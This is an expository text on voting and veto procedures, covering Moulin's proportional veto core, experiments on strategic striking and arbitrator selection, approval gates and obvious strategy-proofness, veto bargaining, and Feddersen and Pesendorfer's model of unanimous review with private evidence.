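Some options can't win in any order, even if nobody knows who will move first. Moulin identified the ones that remain possible by giving veto power to groups as well as individuals. If there are *n* voters and *m* options, a group of *k* voters can veto

⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The group's share of the vetoes is thus roughly proportional to its share of the voters. Subtracting one ensures that all the voters together can veto only *m* − 1 options, so that something is left. On the board of three directors, one director can veto one option, two can veto two, and all three can veto three.

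A group of voters blocks an option X if all its members prefer every option in some set to X, and together they have enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group blocks. If Erin's ranking were C, B, A, no reform, she and Dev would both prefer B and C to A. Together they could veto A and "no reform", so A would not be in the core.

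When there is one more option than there are voters, a group of *k* voters can veto *k* options, and the core is the set of options that satisfy Hall's condition. A group of *k* voters can block option A exactly when there are fewer than *k* options that at least one of them likes less than A, because they can then veto all of those and A as well. Every option in the core can therefore win under some order of strikes, and every winner is in the core, whether the voters are sincere or strategic.

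For other numbers of options, Moulin proposed voting by veto tokens. The procedure makes several copies of each voter and each option, in numbers chosen so that one copy of an option remains after the copies of the voters sincerely strike the rest. Ianovski and Kondratev reproduce his proof that the winner is in the core whatever the order of turns. Moulin also proved that the core always contains at least one option. If the rule gave groups any more veto power while still treating all voters alike, the core would sometimes be empty.

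How much this guarantee narrows the result depends on the preferences. In an example by Ianovski and Kondratev with four voters and five options, only one option is in the core, so it wins in every order. When they add a fifth voter but no new option, the core grows to four of the five options, because a single voter can no longer block anything. On the board of directors, all three plans are in the core. The directors are sure to avoid "no reform", but which plan they adopt depends entirely on the order.

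Ianovski and Kondratev also simulated groups with random rankings. With three voters and four options, the core contained 35 per cent of the options on average, or about 1.4 of the four, so the order made no difference in most groups. With ten voters and eleven options, the core contained 36 per cent, or about four options, so whoever sets the order has much more room to influence the result. Real rankings are seldom random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

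Changing the list of options can also weaken the guarantee. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that adding enough options that everybody dislikes can enlarge the core until it includes every original option except those that are worse for everyone than some other option, because the voters use up their veto power on the new options. Their example is a group of English speakers who choose a film from a library of all films instead of only English-language ones. Mashechkin and Novikova's chair uses the same method on a smaller scale when she brings in a director with an unpopular plan.

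An observer who knows only the winner can rule out certain combinations of rankings, because the winner is in the core. If A wins on the board, Dev and Erin can't both have ranked it just above "no reform". But either of them could have done so alone, and the observer can't tell from the result which of them did.

### How people vote in experiments

*Sophisticated voting under the sequential voting by veto* reports Yuval's laboratory experiment, the first empirical study of strategic behaviour under Mueller's procedure. The results favoured the canonical model in groups of three and the sincere model in groups of five. Participants used all three of Felsenthal and Machover's ways of voting, and Yuval found signs that they learned during the experiment. Mashechkin and Novikova summarise the result by saying that voters in larger groups use information about the others' preferences less often.

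Thinking ahead is harder in a larger group. Three voters can strike options from a list of four in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, while five voters can strike options from a list of six in 720 ways. Working through the voters in reverse order is much quicker than checking every sequence, but people may not think of it. The first voter in a group of five also has to keep four other voters' rankings in mind, rather than two in a group of three.

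Given these results, an observer who has to guess voters' preferences does better to read the record backwards in a group of three and to take the strikes at face value in a group of five. The model that predicts better can still be wrong much of the time, so the results don't mean that voters in groups of three usually vote canonically. The last voter's strike doesn't help to choose between the two models, because both require that person to remove the worse of the last two options.

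*On the Selection of Arbitrators* (De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, 2014) provides more detailed evidence from two-person procedures. In veto-rank, a common method, the employer and the union receive the same list of an odd number of arbitrators. Each side secretly strikes just under half of the names and ranks the rest. The job goes to the arbitrator with the best combined rank among those neither side struck. The researchers compared this with their own procedure, shortlisting, in which one side selects just over half of the names and the other side chooses one of them. With five names, the first side in effect strikes two openly, and the second side then strikes two more.

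The experiment involved 158 students at New York University, 70 of whom used veto-rank and 88 shortlisting. The students played 40 rounds in randomly matched pairs. Each round had five options, each worth between $0 and $1.00 to each player, and the values changed every ten rounds. In the table, a truthful player in veto-rank is one who strikes their two worst options and ranks the other three in their true order of preference. A result is inefficient if there was another option that both players preferred.

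| Rankings of the two players | Truthful play in veto-rank | Inefficient results in veto-rank | Inefficient results in shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abcde* and *edcba* | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| *abcde* and *bacde* | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| *abcde* and *cbade* | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| *abcde* and *ecabd* | 26% | 19% | 7% |

The percentages for truthful play are upper limits on how many people voted naively, since a strategic player may also find that truthful play is her best choice. The rankings *abcde* and *bacde* show why it often isn't. If both players are truthful, *a* and *b* tie, and a lottery decides between them. The first player can make sure of *a* by striking *b*, her second choice, instead of *d*. Of the players who weren't truthful with these rankings, 69 per cent chose a best reply to a truthful opponent. But if both players do this, they strike each other's favourites and end up with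 *c*, which both like less than *a* or *b*.

Experience didn't make inefficient results less common. With the same pair of rankings, they made up 6 per cent of results among groups that met it early in the session and 12 per cent among those that met it later. Shortlisting did better because the second player could see what the first had done.

However, de Clippel and colleagues describe an unpublished 1986 paper in which the economists David Bloom and Christopher Cavanagh concluded that truthful voting is an equilibrium in veto-rank if each side considers every possible ranking by the other equally likely. The students knew each other's rankings, and de Clippel and colleagues argue that employers and unions with a long relationship will often know them too.

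### Inferring preferences from real votes

Bloom and Cavanagh had also tried to infer preferences from actual votes. Using veto-rank records from New Jersey in 1980, they found that employers ranked economists more highly than unions did. If the parties ranked sincerely, employers liked economists more. To check for sincerity, they repeated the analysis using only each party's first choice, assuming that even a strategic party would rank its favourite first. The results barely changed, and Bloom and Cavanagh concluded that there was no evidence of strategic voting.

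De Clippel and colleagues object that a party has no reason to rank its favourite first if it expects the other side to strike that person. In their experiment, a substantial fraction of players in that situation ranked somebody else first. The finding about economists may still be correct, but looking only at first choices doesn't remove the effects of strategy.

De Clippel and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in New Jersey records from 1985 to 1996. In 249 instances, an employer had to rank the same two arbitrators in two different cases, and neither arbitrator was chosen in those cases or in any case between them. The employer reversed the ranking in about a third of these instances. The researchers take these reversals as a sign of strategic voting, assuming that only direct experience with an arbitrator would change an employer's opinion. That is a strong assumption, because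 an employer might prefer one arbitrator for a dispute about pay and the other for a dispute about dismissals.

In open procedures, the last choice should be easier to interpret because the person making it has no later moves to consider. The shortlisting experiment casts some doubt on this too. When the rankings were *abcde* and *cbade*, the first player could get *a* by striking her second and third choices and offering *a* with the two options she liked least, *d* and *e*. The other player would then do best by choosing *a*, which was worth $0.50 to him and $1.00 to her.

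Some second players chose *d* or *e* instead. By choosing *d*, a player gave up $0.25 to reduce the first player's payment from $1.00 to $0.25. De Clippel and colleagues attribute this to resentment, because the first player could have offered *b*, which both ranked second. Players almost never retaliated when the rankings were *abcde* and *bacde*, where no such compromise was available. Anyone who inferred the second player's preferences from the final choice would conclude that this player preferred *d* to *a*, although *d* paid half as much.

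## Approving or blocking one proposal when reviewers want different things

Unlike a striking procedure, an approval gate has only two possible results, passing the proposal or keeping the status quo. If the vote is final, reviewers have little reason to vote strategically.

Suppose the bakery's three partners vote on whether to open on Sundays. One wants the extra income and another would rather have the day off, so they have private values. Suppose also that they won't vote on this again and care only about the result, not about what the others think of someone who blocks.

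### Why sincere voting is safe

A partner who doesn't want to open on Sundays can keep the bakery closed by blocking the proposal, whatever the others do. If she approves, the bakery opens unless somebody else blocks. Approving can never get her a better result than blocking, and it may get her a worse one.

A partner who does want to open can't gain by blocking either, because blocking keeps the bakery closed. If he approves, it opens as long as the others approve too, and otherwise it stays closed, just as if he had blocked.

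Sincere voting is therefore weakly dominant. It never gives a reviewer a worse result than the opposite vote, and it gives a better one whenever the reviewer's vote decides the outcome. A reviewer doesn't need to know what the others want or how they will vote, whereas Ann had to know Ben's ranking to choose her strike.

This proof doesn't depend on the order of votes or on what the reviewers can see, so it holds for a secret ballot and for an open sequence, even if later reviewers react to earlier votes. Majority rule is less robust. *The character of non-manipulable collective choices between two alternatives* (2022) confirms that, with two options, the rules that treat all voters alike and that nobody can manipulate are those that require a fixed number of votes. These include majority rule, so sincere voting is also dominant in a secret majority ballot. But if three people vote openly,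 the last two might be determined to vote against whatever the first supports, and the first would then do better to vote insincerely. At a gate, where a single block defeats a proposal, such colleagues could still defeat one she likes, but she couldn't save it by blocking it herself.

### Why it is also obvious

People don't always notice that a strategy is dominant. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a person might first depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of following it. A procedure that gives everyone such a strategy is obviously strategy-proof.

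An approval gate meets this standard. If the partner who wants Sundays off blocks the proposal, the bakery stays closed on Sundays, and approving it could at best lead to the same result. If the partner who wants to open approves, the worst that can happen is that the bakery stays closed, which blocking would guarantee.

Majority rule fails the test even with a secret ballot. The partner who wants to open could vote yes and lose because the other two vote no, or vote no and win because they both vote yes. To see that he should still vote yes, he has to compare his two options separately for each way the others might vote. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason this way could still recognise it as dominant.

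In a laboratory experiment, Li compared three pairs of procedures. Both procedures in each pair had dominant strategies and should have led to the same results, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. Participants played their dominant strategies significantly more often in that one, even after five rounds of each with feedback. If the same is true of committees, people should vote sincerely more often at an approval gate than under majority rule.

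Bade and Gonczarowski (2016), in *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, show that unanimity is the only supermajority rule that is obviously strategy-proof. Under any other such rule, the first voter can't force either outcome, so she could be outvoted after voting sincerely and get the outcome she wants after voting insincerely. They also describe every obviously strategy-proof way of choosing between two options. People take turns, and each can either impose one particular option or pass the decision on, until the last person chooses between the two. An approval gate is the case in which everyone before the last person can impose only the status quo.

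Reviewers can't do better by colluding either. *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) proves that every rule that is obviously strategy-proof for individuals is also obviously strategy-proof for groups. At a gate, a group that wants the proposal can do no more than approve it. If one member opposes the proposal, the group could only change the result to one that this member likes less.

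These results cover only the vote itself. Li points out that people often have no dominant strategy if they can pay or punish one another afterwards.

### What a final vote leaves off the record

An observer had to know whether voters were sincere, canonical or otherwise strategic before interpreting their strikes. That knowledge matters much less at a gate with a final vote. Kleiner and Moldovanu, in *Content-based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting*, note that where sincere voting is an equilibrium, nobody can tell it from strategic voting by the votes alone. The observer doesn't need to, because both kinds of voter reveal the same preference.

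The one exception is that a reviewer who is sure a colleague will block loses nothing by voting insincerely. For example, a partner who wants to open on Sundays might block the proposal simply because he knows the next partner will. But if the proposal passes, an observer can conclude that no reviewer preferred the status quo, since any of them could have kept it by blocking.

A failed proposal leaves a poorer record, especially if voting stops at the first block. Suppose each of *n* reviewers would block with probability *r*, independently of the others. The first reviewer always votes. The second votes only if the first approves, which has probability 1 − *r*, the third only if the first two approve, which has probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected number of recorded votes is the sum of these probabilities:

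1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + … + (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) ÷ *r*.

With five reviewers and *r* = 0.2, this comes to (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 3.4, so on average 1.6 of the five judgements go unrecorded. All of the missing judgements come from proposals that fail, which receive about 2.6 recorded votes on average.

Adding reviewers does little to lengthen the record, because the expected number of votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is five when *r* = 0.2.

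| Reviewers | Chance that the proposal passes | Expected number of recorded votes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 33% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1% | 4.9 |

The record of a failed proposal always contains exactly one block, whether one reviewer opposed it or all of them did. With five reviewers, about 61 per cent of failed proposals have a single opponent and the rest have more. An observer can tell these cases apart for certain only if the fifth reviewer blocks, because the other four must then have approved.

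Counting blocks is also a poor way to compare reviewers. The first reviewer blocks 20 per cent of all proposals and the fifth only 8 per cent, although they are equally strict, because most proposals never reach the fifth. Dividing each reviewer's blocks by the number of votes they cast corrects for this only if the reviewers' judgements are independent. Suppose instead that nobody objects to half of the proposals, while each reviewer blocks any of the other half with probability 0.4. The first reviewer still blocks 20 per cent of the proposals she sees, but the fifth blocks only about 5 per cent of those he sees, because the others have already stopped most of the controversial ones.

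The group could ask everyone to vote even after a block, but the remaining reviewers would know that their votes couldn't affect the result and might vote carelessly. A secret, simultaneous ballot avoids this problem because nobody knows whether a colleague has blocked. Everyone still has a reason to vote sincerely, and the group records all the judgements.

Even a complete record contains little about each reviewer's preferences. A sincere block shows that the reviewer prefers the status quo to the proposal, but not how strongly, or what change would have satisfied her.

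### Blocking to get a better proposal

Sincere voting may stop being dominant if another vote will follow. Kleiner and Moldovanu give an example with three options and majority rule, which we can apply to the bakery. The partners first vote on whether to stay closed on Sundays or open in the morning. They then vote between the winner and opening all day. From best to worst, their rankings are:

- Partner 1: closed, morning, all day
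- Partner 2: morning, all day, closed
- Partner 3: all day, morning, closed

If everyone votes sincerely, "morning" wins both votes by two to one. But if partner 3, who likes "all day" most and "closed" least, votes for "closed" in the first round, "closed" beats "morning" and then loses to "all day".

A reviewer at a gate has a similar opportunity if the proposer can revise a blocked proposal and try again. President Barack Obama ended one of his veto messages by promising to sign the bill if Congress sent it back with his concerns addressed. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) quotes his message and models such cases. In the model, a proposer who doesn't know exactly what a reviewer wants keeps making offers until the reviewer accepts one. Both would rather agree sooner than later.

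Suppose one partner proposes how much to spend on a new shopfront, and a second partner, the reviewer, has to agree. The proposer wants to spend $10,000. The reviewer would ideally spend either $4,000 (the "modest" type) or $6,000 (the "keen" type), but only she knows which. Her gain over spending nothing is her ideal amount minus the distance between that amount and the offer, as in the two-type example that Ali and colleagues use.

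| Offer | Gain if she is modest | Gain if she is keen |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| $8,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| $10,000 | −2,000 | 2,000 |

If the proposer could make only one offer and knew the reviewer's preferences, he would ask a keen reviewer for the full $10,000 he wants and a modest one for $8,000, the most she would accept. As Ali and colleagues note, there are no vetoes in that case. If he didn't know her preferences, she might block his only offer, but her block would be sincere.

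Now suppose the proposer can make further offers after a block. He asks for $10,000, expecting a keen reviewer to accept and a modest one to block. If the reviewer blocks, he will conclude that she is modest and lower his request to $8,000. A keen reviewer who foresees this will also block the $10,000 request, as long as she doesn't mind the delay too much, because she gains twice as much from $8,000. Her block is insincere because she prefers the $10,000 offer to the status quo.

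A keen reviewer therefore won't always accept $10,000 if blocking it will bring the offer down to $8,000. In one kind of equilibrium, which Ali and colleagues call skimming, the proposer starts high and gradually comes down to $8,000. A modest reviewer blocks every offer above $8,000, while a keen one accepts each with some probability. Each block makes it more likely that the reviewer is modest, but doesn't prove it. For example, if both types were equally likely at first and a keen reviewer accepted half the time, the chance that the reviewer is keen would fall from a half to a third after one block.

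The proposer can also start with a low offer, which Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. He first offers slightly less than $2,000. A modest reviewer accepts this, but a keen one blocks it. The proposer then knows that she is keen and asks for $10,000 from then on. She is willing to wait because she likes $10,000 as much as $2,000, so she prefers it to the first offer by just enough to make up for the delay. A modest reviewer gains nothing by blocking, because to her an offer of $10,000 is worse than no shopfront at all.

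In both equilibria, a keen reviewer blocks an offer that she prefers to spending nothing. But blocking the high offer is evidence that she wants to spend less, while blocking the low offer shows that she wants to spend more. An observer who knows that she blocked an offer, but not which one, can't tell whether to raise or lower the estimate of how much she wants to spend.

When delay matters little, the proposer does better by leapfrogging than by settling for $8,000 if he thinks the reviewer is more than about 75 per cent likely to be keen. At 75 per cent, a 75 per cent chance of $10,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $2,000 average $8,000. If he is even more confident, there is an equilibrium in which he first asks for $10,000 and may leapfrog later.

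Approvals are easier to interpret than blocks, which become ambiguous when more offers can follow. A reviewer who can block every later offer can always keep the status quo, so she will accept only an offer she likes at least as much, as she would in a final vote.

The final agreement may reveal much more about a reviewer's preference than her earlier blocks do. Ali and colleagues also consider a reviewer whose ideal amount could be anywhere in a range, including zero. If both sides are patient, there is a skimming equilibrium in which the proposer lowers the offers so quickly that a reviewer who wants some spending gets almost exactly her ideal amount, unless she wants more than the proposer does. An observer could then infer her preference from the final figure, even though she blocked acceptable offers to reach it.

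The outcome reveals less about what reviewers want under leapfrogging. The proposer first offers the status quo and then makes offers that fall to a minimum, say $4,000. Reviewers who want less than half of that minimum ($2,000) end up with no spending, and those who want between $2,000 and $4,000 all agree to $4,000. Only reviewers who want more than $4,000 get roughly what they want. Both equilibria can exist in the same situation, and Ali and colleagues suggest that norms determine which one people follow. An observer would have to know the norm to interpret the result.

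Ali and colleagues extend the model to committees that decide by majority. The median member then behaves as a single reviewer would, provided that the members know one another's preferences and the proposer sees only whether each offer passes. At an open approval gate, any member can block an offer, and the proposer sees how each member voted. A member who wants to spend little may block a high offer, while one who wants to spend a lot may block a low offer in the hope of getting a higher one.

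### Blocking to see the next candidate

A reviewer may also block an acceptable proposal that nobody will revise, to wait for a different one. *Search Committees* (Moldovanu and Shi, 2010) studies a committee that needs unanimity to accept an option and otherwise continues a costly search. *The Secretary Problem with a Selection Committee* (Alpern and Baston, 2016) analyses a simpler case in which two people who care about different skills interview job candidates one at a time. If they disagree about a candidate, she gets the job with a fixed probability. When that probability is zero, both must approve her, so the procedure is an approval gate.

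Suppose there are three candidates, and the third gets the job if the first two are rejected. Each skill is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. Each selector expects the third candidate to be worth 50, and so accepts the second only if she is worth more than 50 to them. The chance that both accept her is one in four, and in that case she is worth 75 on average to each. Going on to the second interview is therefore worth ¼ × 75 + ¾ × 50 ≈ 56 to each selector.

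A selector will thus block a candidate worth 53 who is interviewed first, but would accept the same candidate if they were interviewed second. Alpern and Baston prove that selectors in their model become less choosy as they reject more candidates. A block shows only that the candidate is worth less than the selector expects from continuing, so an early block is weaker evidence of a bad candidate than a late one.

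### When vetoes are limited

So far, reviewers have been able to block as often as they like. If they have only a few vetoes, blocking one proposal may leave them unable to stop a worse one.

Suppose a partner may block one purchase a year. The first purchase would cost her $200, and there is an even chance that a later one would cost her $600. By keeping her veto she avoids an expected loss of $300, so she lets the first purchase through. Her approval is insincere, and an observer who took it at face value would conclude that she wanted the purchase.

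*A sequential selection game with vetoes* (2009) examines a hiring committee of two members who each start with a fixed number of vetoes. After each interview, both say whether they accept the candidate. If only one accepts, the other can use a veto. The candidate is hired if at least one member accepts her and neither vetoes her. Unlike a reviewer at an ordinary gate, a member with no vetoes left can't block a candidate the other member accepts.

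The effect of a limited stock of vetoes is easiest to see if one member accepts everybody. Suppose again that there are three candidates, that the third gets the job if the others don't, and that the other member values each somewhere between 0 and 100. If she has one veto and uses it on the first candidate, the second gets the job, with an expected value of 50, so she vetoes the first only if that person is worth less than 50 to her. If she has two vetoes, she can veto the first candidate and still reject a second who is worth less than 50. This raises the expected value of vetoing the first candidate to ½ × 75 + ½ × 50 = 62.5, so she vetoes any first candidate worth less than that.

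A candidate worth 55 would therefore get the job if the member has one veto but not if she has two. To interpret a veto, an observer has to know how many the member had left. In this example, a member who uses her only veto shows a stronger dislike of the candidate than one who has another in reserve.

The members can also try to use up each other's vetoes. In a similar game studied in *Analysis and design of selection committees* (2009), members give their opinions in a fixed order, and one may say yes to a candidate he doesn't want. Suppose neither member wants the candidate. If the first says no, the second can say no too, and no veto is used. If the first says yes, the second has to use a veto to stop the candidate. The first member can then push through a later candidate whom the second would have liked to stop. As Alpern and Baston explain, the first member can safely say yes because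 he knows the second also finds the candidate unacceptable.

A member may therefore approve a candidate in this game because she likes him or because she expects someone else to veto him. A veto is more reliable evidence of dislike, because the member who casts it has one fewer to use later. But it shows only that she would rather continue with one veto fewer than hire this person, not that she would rather leave the job unfilled.

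More vetoes don't always help the person who holds them. *A sequential selection game with vetoes* describes situations in which a member would prefer the other member to have an extra veto, and some in which a member would like to give one away. More vetoes don't always help the firm either. *Analysis and design of selection committees* finds that when candidates' qualities are evenly spread, the firm gets better candidates if the members have more vetoes, but it also gives a distribution for which extra vetoes lead to worse hires.

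## Approving or blocking when reviewers share a goal but hold different evidence

The bakery's partners had private values about Sunday opening, so they could safely vote sincerely. They have common values when deciding whether to buy an oven, so one partner's approval gives the others a reason to think better of the purchase. A strategic partner takes this into account even in a secret ballot.

### Reasoning from being pivotal

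In the earlier example, with even odds and signals that are correct 80 per cent of the time, the partner with the only bad signal voted sincerely and blocked the oven, although the three signals together favoured it.

A strategic partner with a bad signal can do better than voting by it if he expects the other two to vote by theirs. His vote matters only if both approve, which means both have good signals. Those two signals outweigh his bad one, so he should approve.

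But if all three reason this way, nobody ever blocks. He then learns nothing about the others' signals from their approvals, so he should go back to following his own. In equilibrium, therefore, the partners can neither all follow their signals nor all ignore them.

In the equilibrium where all partners use the same strategy, a partner with a good signal always approves, and one with a bad signal approves with probability 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Each partner therefore approves a profitable oven with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/7 = 6/7 and an unprofitable one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7, so each approval doubles the odds that the oven is profitable. Two approvals make the odds four to one, and a bad signal brings them back to even, so a partner with a bad signal is indifferent between approving and blocking.

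When the partners vote strategically, they reject a good oven 37 per cent of the time, down from 49 per cent if everyone followed their signals, but they buy a bad one 7.9 per cent of the time, up from 0.8 per cent. On average they make slightly fewer mistakes. They would do much better under majority rule, where the error rate is 10.4 per cent for both kinds of oven. A partner is then pivotal only if the other two disagree, in which case the others' signals cancel out and each partner has good reason to follow their own.

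### Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model

The political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed this argument in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), which concerns juries that must be unanimous to convict. The jurors all want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. At an approval gate, convicting corresponds to approving, and guilt corresponds to safety.

In the model, *n* reviewers vote simultaneously, without discussion, on a proposal that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer gets an independent signal that is correct with probability *p* > 1/2. They all want the proposal to pass only if the probability that it is safe exceeds a shared threshold *q*. Equivalently, they lose *q* if an unsafe proposal passes and 1 − *q* if a safe one is rejected.

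A good signal multiplies the odds that the proposal is safe by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a bad signal divides them by the same amount. If the others vote informatively, a pivotal reviewer with bad evidence is looking at *n* − 1 good signals and one bad one. The bad signal cancels one of the good ones, so informative voting fails when

(*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻² > *q*/(1 − *q*).

With signals that are correct 80 per cent of the time and a threshold of 0.9, the left side is 4ⁿ⁻² and the right side is 9, so informative voting is an equilibrium with two or three reviewers but not with four. Raising the threshold makes little difference. At 0.99, informative voting fails with six reviewers, and twelve reviewers could vote informatively only if the threshold were above 0.999999.

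When informative voting fails, reviewers with bad evidence approve with some probability σ, while those with good evidence always approve. A reviewer then approves a safe proposal with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)σ and an unsafe one with probability 1 − *p* + *p*σ. Let *K* be the first of these divided by the second, so that each approval multiplies the odds of safety by *K*. A reviewer with bad evidence will approve some of the time and block the rest only if she is indifferent between the two, which requires that

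*K*ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − *p*)/*p* = *q*/(1 − *q*).

Solving this for *K*, and then for σ, gives

*K* = [*qp* ÷ ((1 − *q*)(1 − *p*))]^(1/(*n* − 1)) and

σ = (*p* − *K*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*Kp* − (1 − *p*)).

It may seem odd for a careful reviewer to leave her vote to chance, and Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, offer an interpretation in which she doesn't. They replace the single bad signal with a range of signals that are all equally strong evidence against the proposal. Reviewers block if their signal falls in the lower part of the range and approve if it falls in the upper part. Their votes still look random to colleagues and observers.

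The group also has a less useful equilibrium in which everyone blocks regardless of the evidence, so the votes reveal nothing about what the reviewers know. If all the others are going to block, a single approval cannot change the result, so nobody gains by approving.

### Twelve reviewers

Feddersen and Pesendorfer work out the case of twelve jurors with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.9. *K* is then the eleventh root of 9 × 4 = 36, or about 1.385. This makes σ about 0.58, so a reviewer with bad evidence is more likely to approve than to block.

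An unsafe proposal gets each reviewer's approval with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.576 ≈ 0.661, so it passes with probability 0.661¹² ≈ 0.0069. A safe one gets each approval with probability 0.915 and passes only 35 per cent of the time. The table compares this equilibrium with other ways of voting and with a rule that requires at least seven of the twelve reviewers to approve. The average loss weights the two kinds of mistake by 0.9 and 0.1, the values that go with the threshold.

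| Rule and voting | Unsafe proposals that pass | Safe proposals that fail | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, sincere | 0% | 100% | 0.050 |
| Unanimity, informative | 0.0000004% | 93% | 0.047 |
| Unanimity, equilibrium | 0.69% | 65% | 0.036 |
| 7 of 12, equilibrium | 0.39% | 1.9% | 0.003 |

In the first row, a reviewer with good evidence is only 80 per cent confident that the proposal is safe. This is below the threshold, so she would block if her vote alone decided the outcome. Sincere reviewers would therefore reject everything. In equilibrium, the reviewers with good evidence approve insincerely too, because they rely on evidence they expect the others to have.

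Under the unanimity rule, strategic voting serves the group better than informative voting because it lets many more safe proposals pass and only a few more unsafe ones. The poor results come from the rule itself. A group might require unanimity to keep unsafe proposals from passing, but more of them pass than under the 7-of-12 rule, and most safe proposals fail.

Under the 7-of-12 rule, a reviewer is pivotal when exactly six of the other eleven approve. If the others have voted informatively and her own evidence is bad, there are six signals on each side, so the odds are even and she blocks. If her evidence is good, the count is seven to five, the odds are sixteen to one in favor, and she approves. Informative voting is therefore an equilibrium. Seven good signals are also the fewest that would convince someone who could see all twelve, so the group always makes the decision that its pooled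 evidence supports. A different threshold or accuracy could require a different number of approvals.

This comparison assumes that the signals are independent. If the other eleven reviewers all vote by the same report, their approvals amount to a single good signal, as with the partners who shared a sales forecast. So reviewers who know that their colleagues share sources have much less reason to approve against their own evidence. Duggan and Martinelli leave correlated signals for later work.

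The comparison also assumes that the proposal doesn't depend on the voting rule. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) limits the case against unanimity to issues that arise independently of the vote, and notes that unanimity rules are common. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, for instance, a company in the United States can restructure outstanding debt only if all the creditors agree. A proposer who needs every creditor's consent may make a different offer from one who needs only a majority, and the table doesn't capture that difference.

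### What an observer can infer

In the twelve-reviewer equilibrium, only reviewers with a bad signal block. A block therefore proves that the reviewer had a bad signal, and it divides the odds of safety by four, just as seeing the signal would.

An approval is much weaker evidence than a block. It multiplies the odds by 1.385 rather than by four, because many reviewers who approve have bad evidence. A reviewer is as likely to have good evidence as bad before she votes, and her approval raises the chance that her evidence was good to only 63 per cent. It takes more than four approvals to outweigh one block.

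If all twelve reviewers approve, the odds that the proposal is safe are 1.385¹², or about fifty to one. An observer who assumed that each reviewer had voted according to their own evidence would put the odds at 4¹², or almost seventeen million to one. When an unsafe proposal passes, an average of 8.4 of the twelve approvals come from reviewers whose own evidence suggested it was unsafe.

A proposal that fails can still be probably safe. Suppose every vote is recorded, and there are eleven approvals and one block. The approvals make the odds that the proposal is safe 36 to one, and the block reduces them to nine to one, or a probability of 90 per cent. This is exactly the threshold, as it must be if the reviewer who blocked was indifferent between approving and blocking. The probability falls to 62 per cent with two blocks and 23 per cent with three. About 59 per cent of the safe proposals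 that fail have only one block.

An observer who learns only that the proposal failed can't separate these cases.

### Adding more reviewers

A larger group does not make up for the weakness of each approval, because the equilibrium condition fixes the combined strength of the approvals. With these values, the approvals of all reviewers but one must together make the odds 36 to one, whether there are four reviewers or four hundred, so each approval is weaker evidence in a larger group.

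| Reviewers | Chance of approving on bad evidence | Unsafe proposals that pass | Safe proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6% | 0.36% | 57% |
| 12 | 58% | 0.69% | 65% |
| 24 | 77% | 0.77% | 68% |
| Limit | 100% | 0.84% | 70% |

Both kinds of mistake become more common as the group grows beyond four. In the limit, an unsafe proposal passes with probability 36^(−*p*/(2*p* − 1)) and a safe one with probability 36^(−(1 − *p*)/(2*p* − 1)). For *p* = 0.8, these probabilities are about 0.008 and 0.30. In a very large group, almost every reviewer with evidence against the proposal still approves it, but there are so many such reviewers that at least one will often block.

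Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that the probability of a mistake goes to zero as the group grows if a proposal needs any fixed fraction of the votes below 100 per cent, but not if it needs unanimity. Under these non-unanimous rules, the expected share of approvals in equilibrium is above the required fraction for a safe proposal and below it for an unsafe one. In a larger group, the actual share is less likely to fall on the wrong side of that fraction by chance. Unanimity leaves no margin for chance variation, because every reviewer has to approve.

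### When evidence comes in degrees

A model with only two signals can't represent the difference between mild and serious doubts. Reviewers may disregard weak negative evidence because they trust their colleagues, but still block if they find something serious.

Duggan and Martinelli use a more general model in which signals can have any strength. They assume that a higher signal is never weaker evidence of safety than a lower one, and that a lone reviewer would block on the lowest signals and approve on the highest. They prove that there is then exactly one equilibrium in which all reviewers use the same cutoff, approving above it and blocking below it. The cutoff falls as more approvals are required, but it always stays strictly inside the range of possible signals, so some evidence is bad enough to make a reviewer block, however many reviewers there are.

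One example uses exponentially distributed signals, which we can picture as component lifetimes. Suppose each reviewer tests one component until it breaks. Components last a year on average if the design is safe and three months if it is unsafe. Breaking at once is the strongest possible evidence that the design is unsafe, but it is only four times as likely with an unsafe design as with a safe one. Surviving for several years is very strong evidence of safety.

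Duggan and Martinelli's formula gives a cutoff of ln(36) ÷ 3*n* years for an approval gate with *n* reviewers, a threshold of 0.9 and even starting odds.

| Reviewers | A reviewer blocks if the component breaks within | Strength of the evidence at the cutoff | Chance that a reviewer blocks an unsafe design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 9 to 1 for "safe" | 99% |
| 12 | 36 days | 3.0 to 1 for "unsafe" | 33% |
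| 100 | 4 days | 3.9 to 1 for "unsafe" | 5% |

A reviewer deciding alone blocks unless the evidence strongly favours the design. In a group of twelve, she blocks only if her evidence points fairly strongly against the design. If her component breaks after 20 days, she blocks in a group of twelve but approves in a group of a hundred. The worst evidence leads her to block in a group of any size, but the larger the group, the worse the evidence must be before she blocks.

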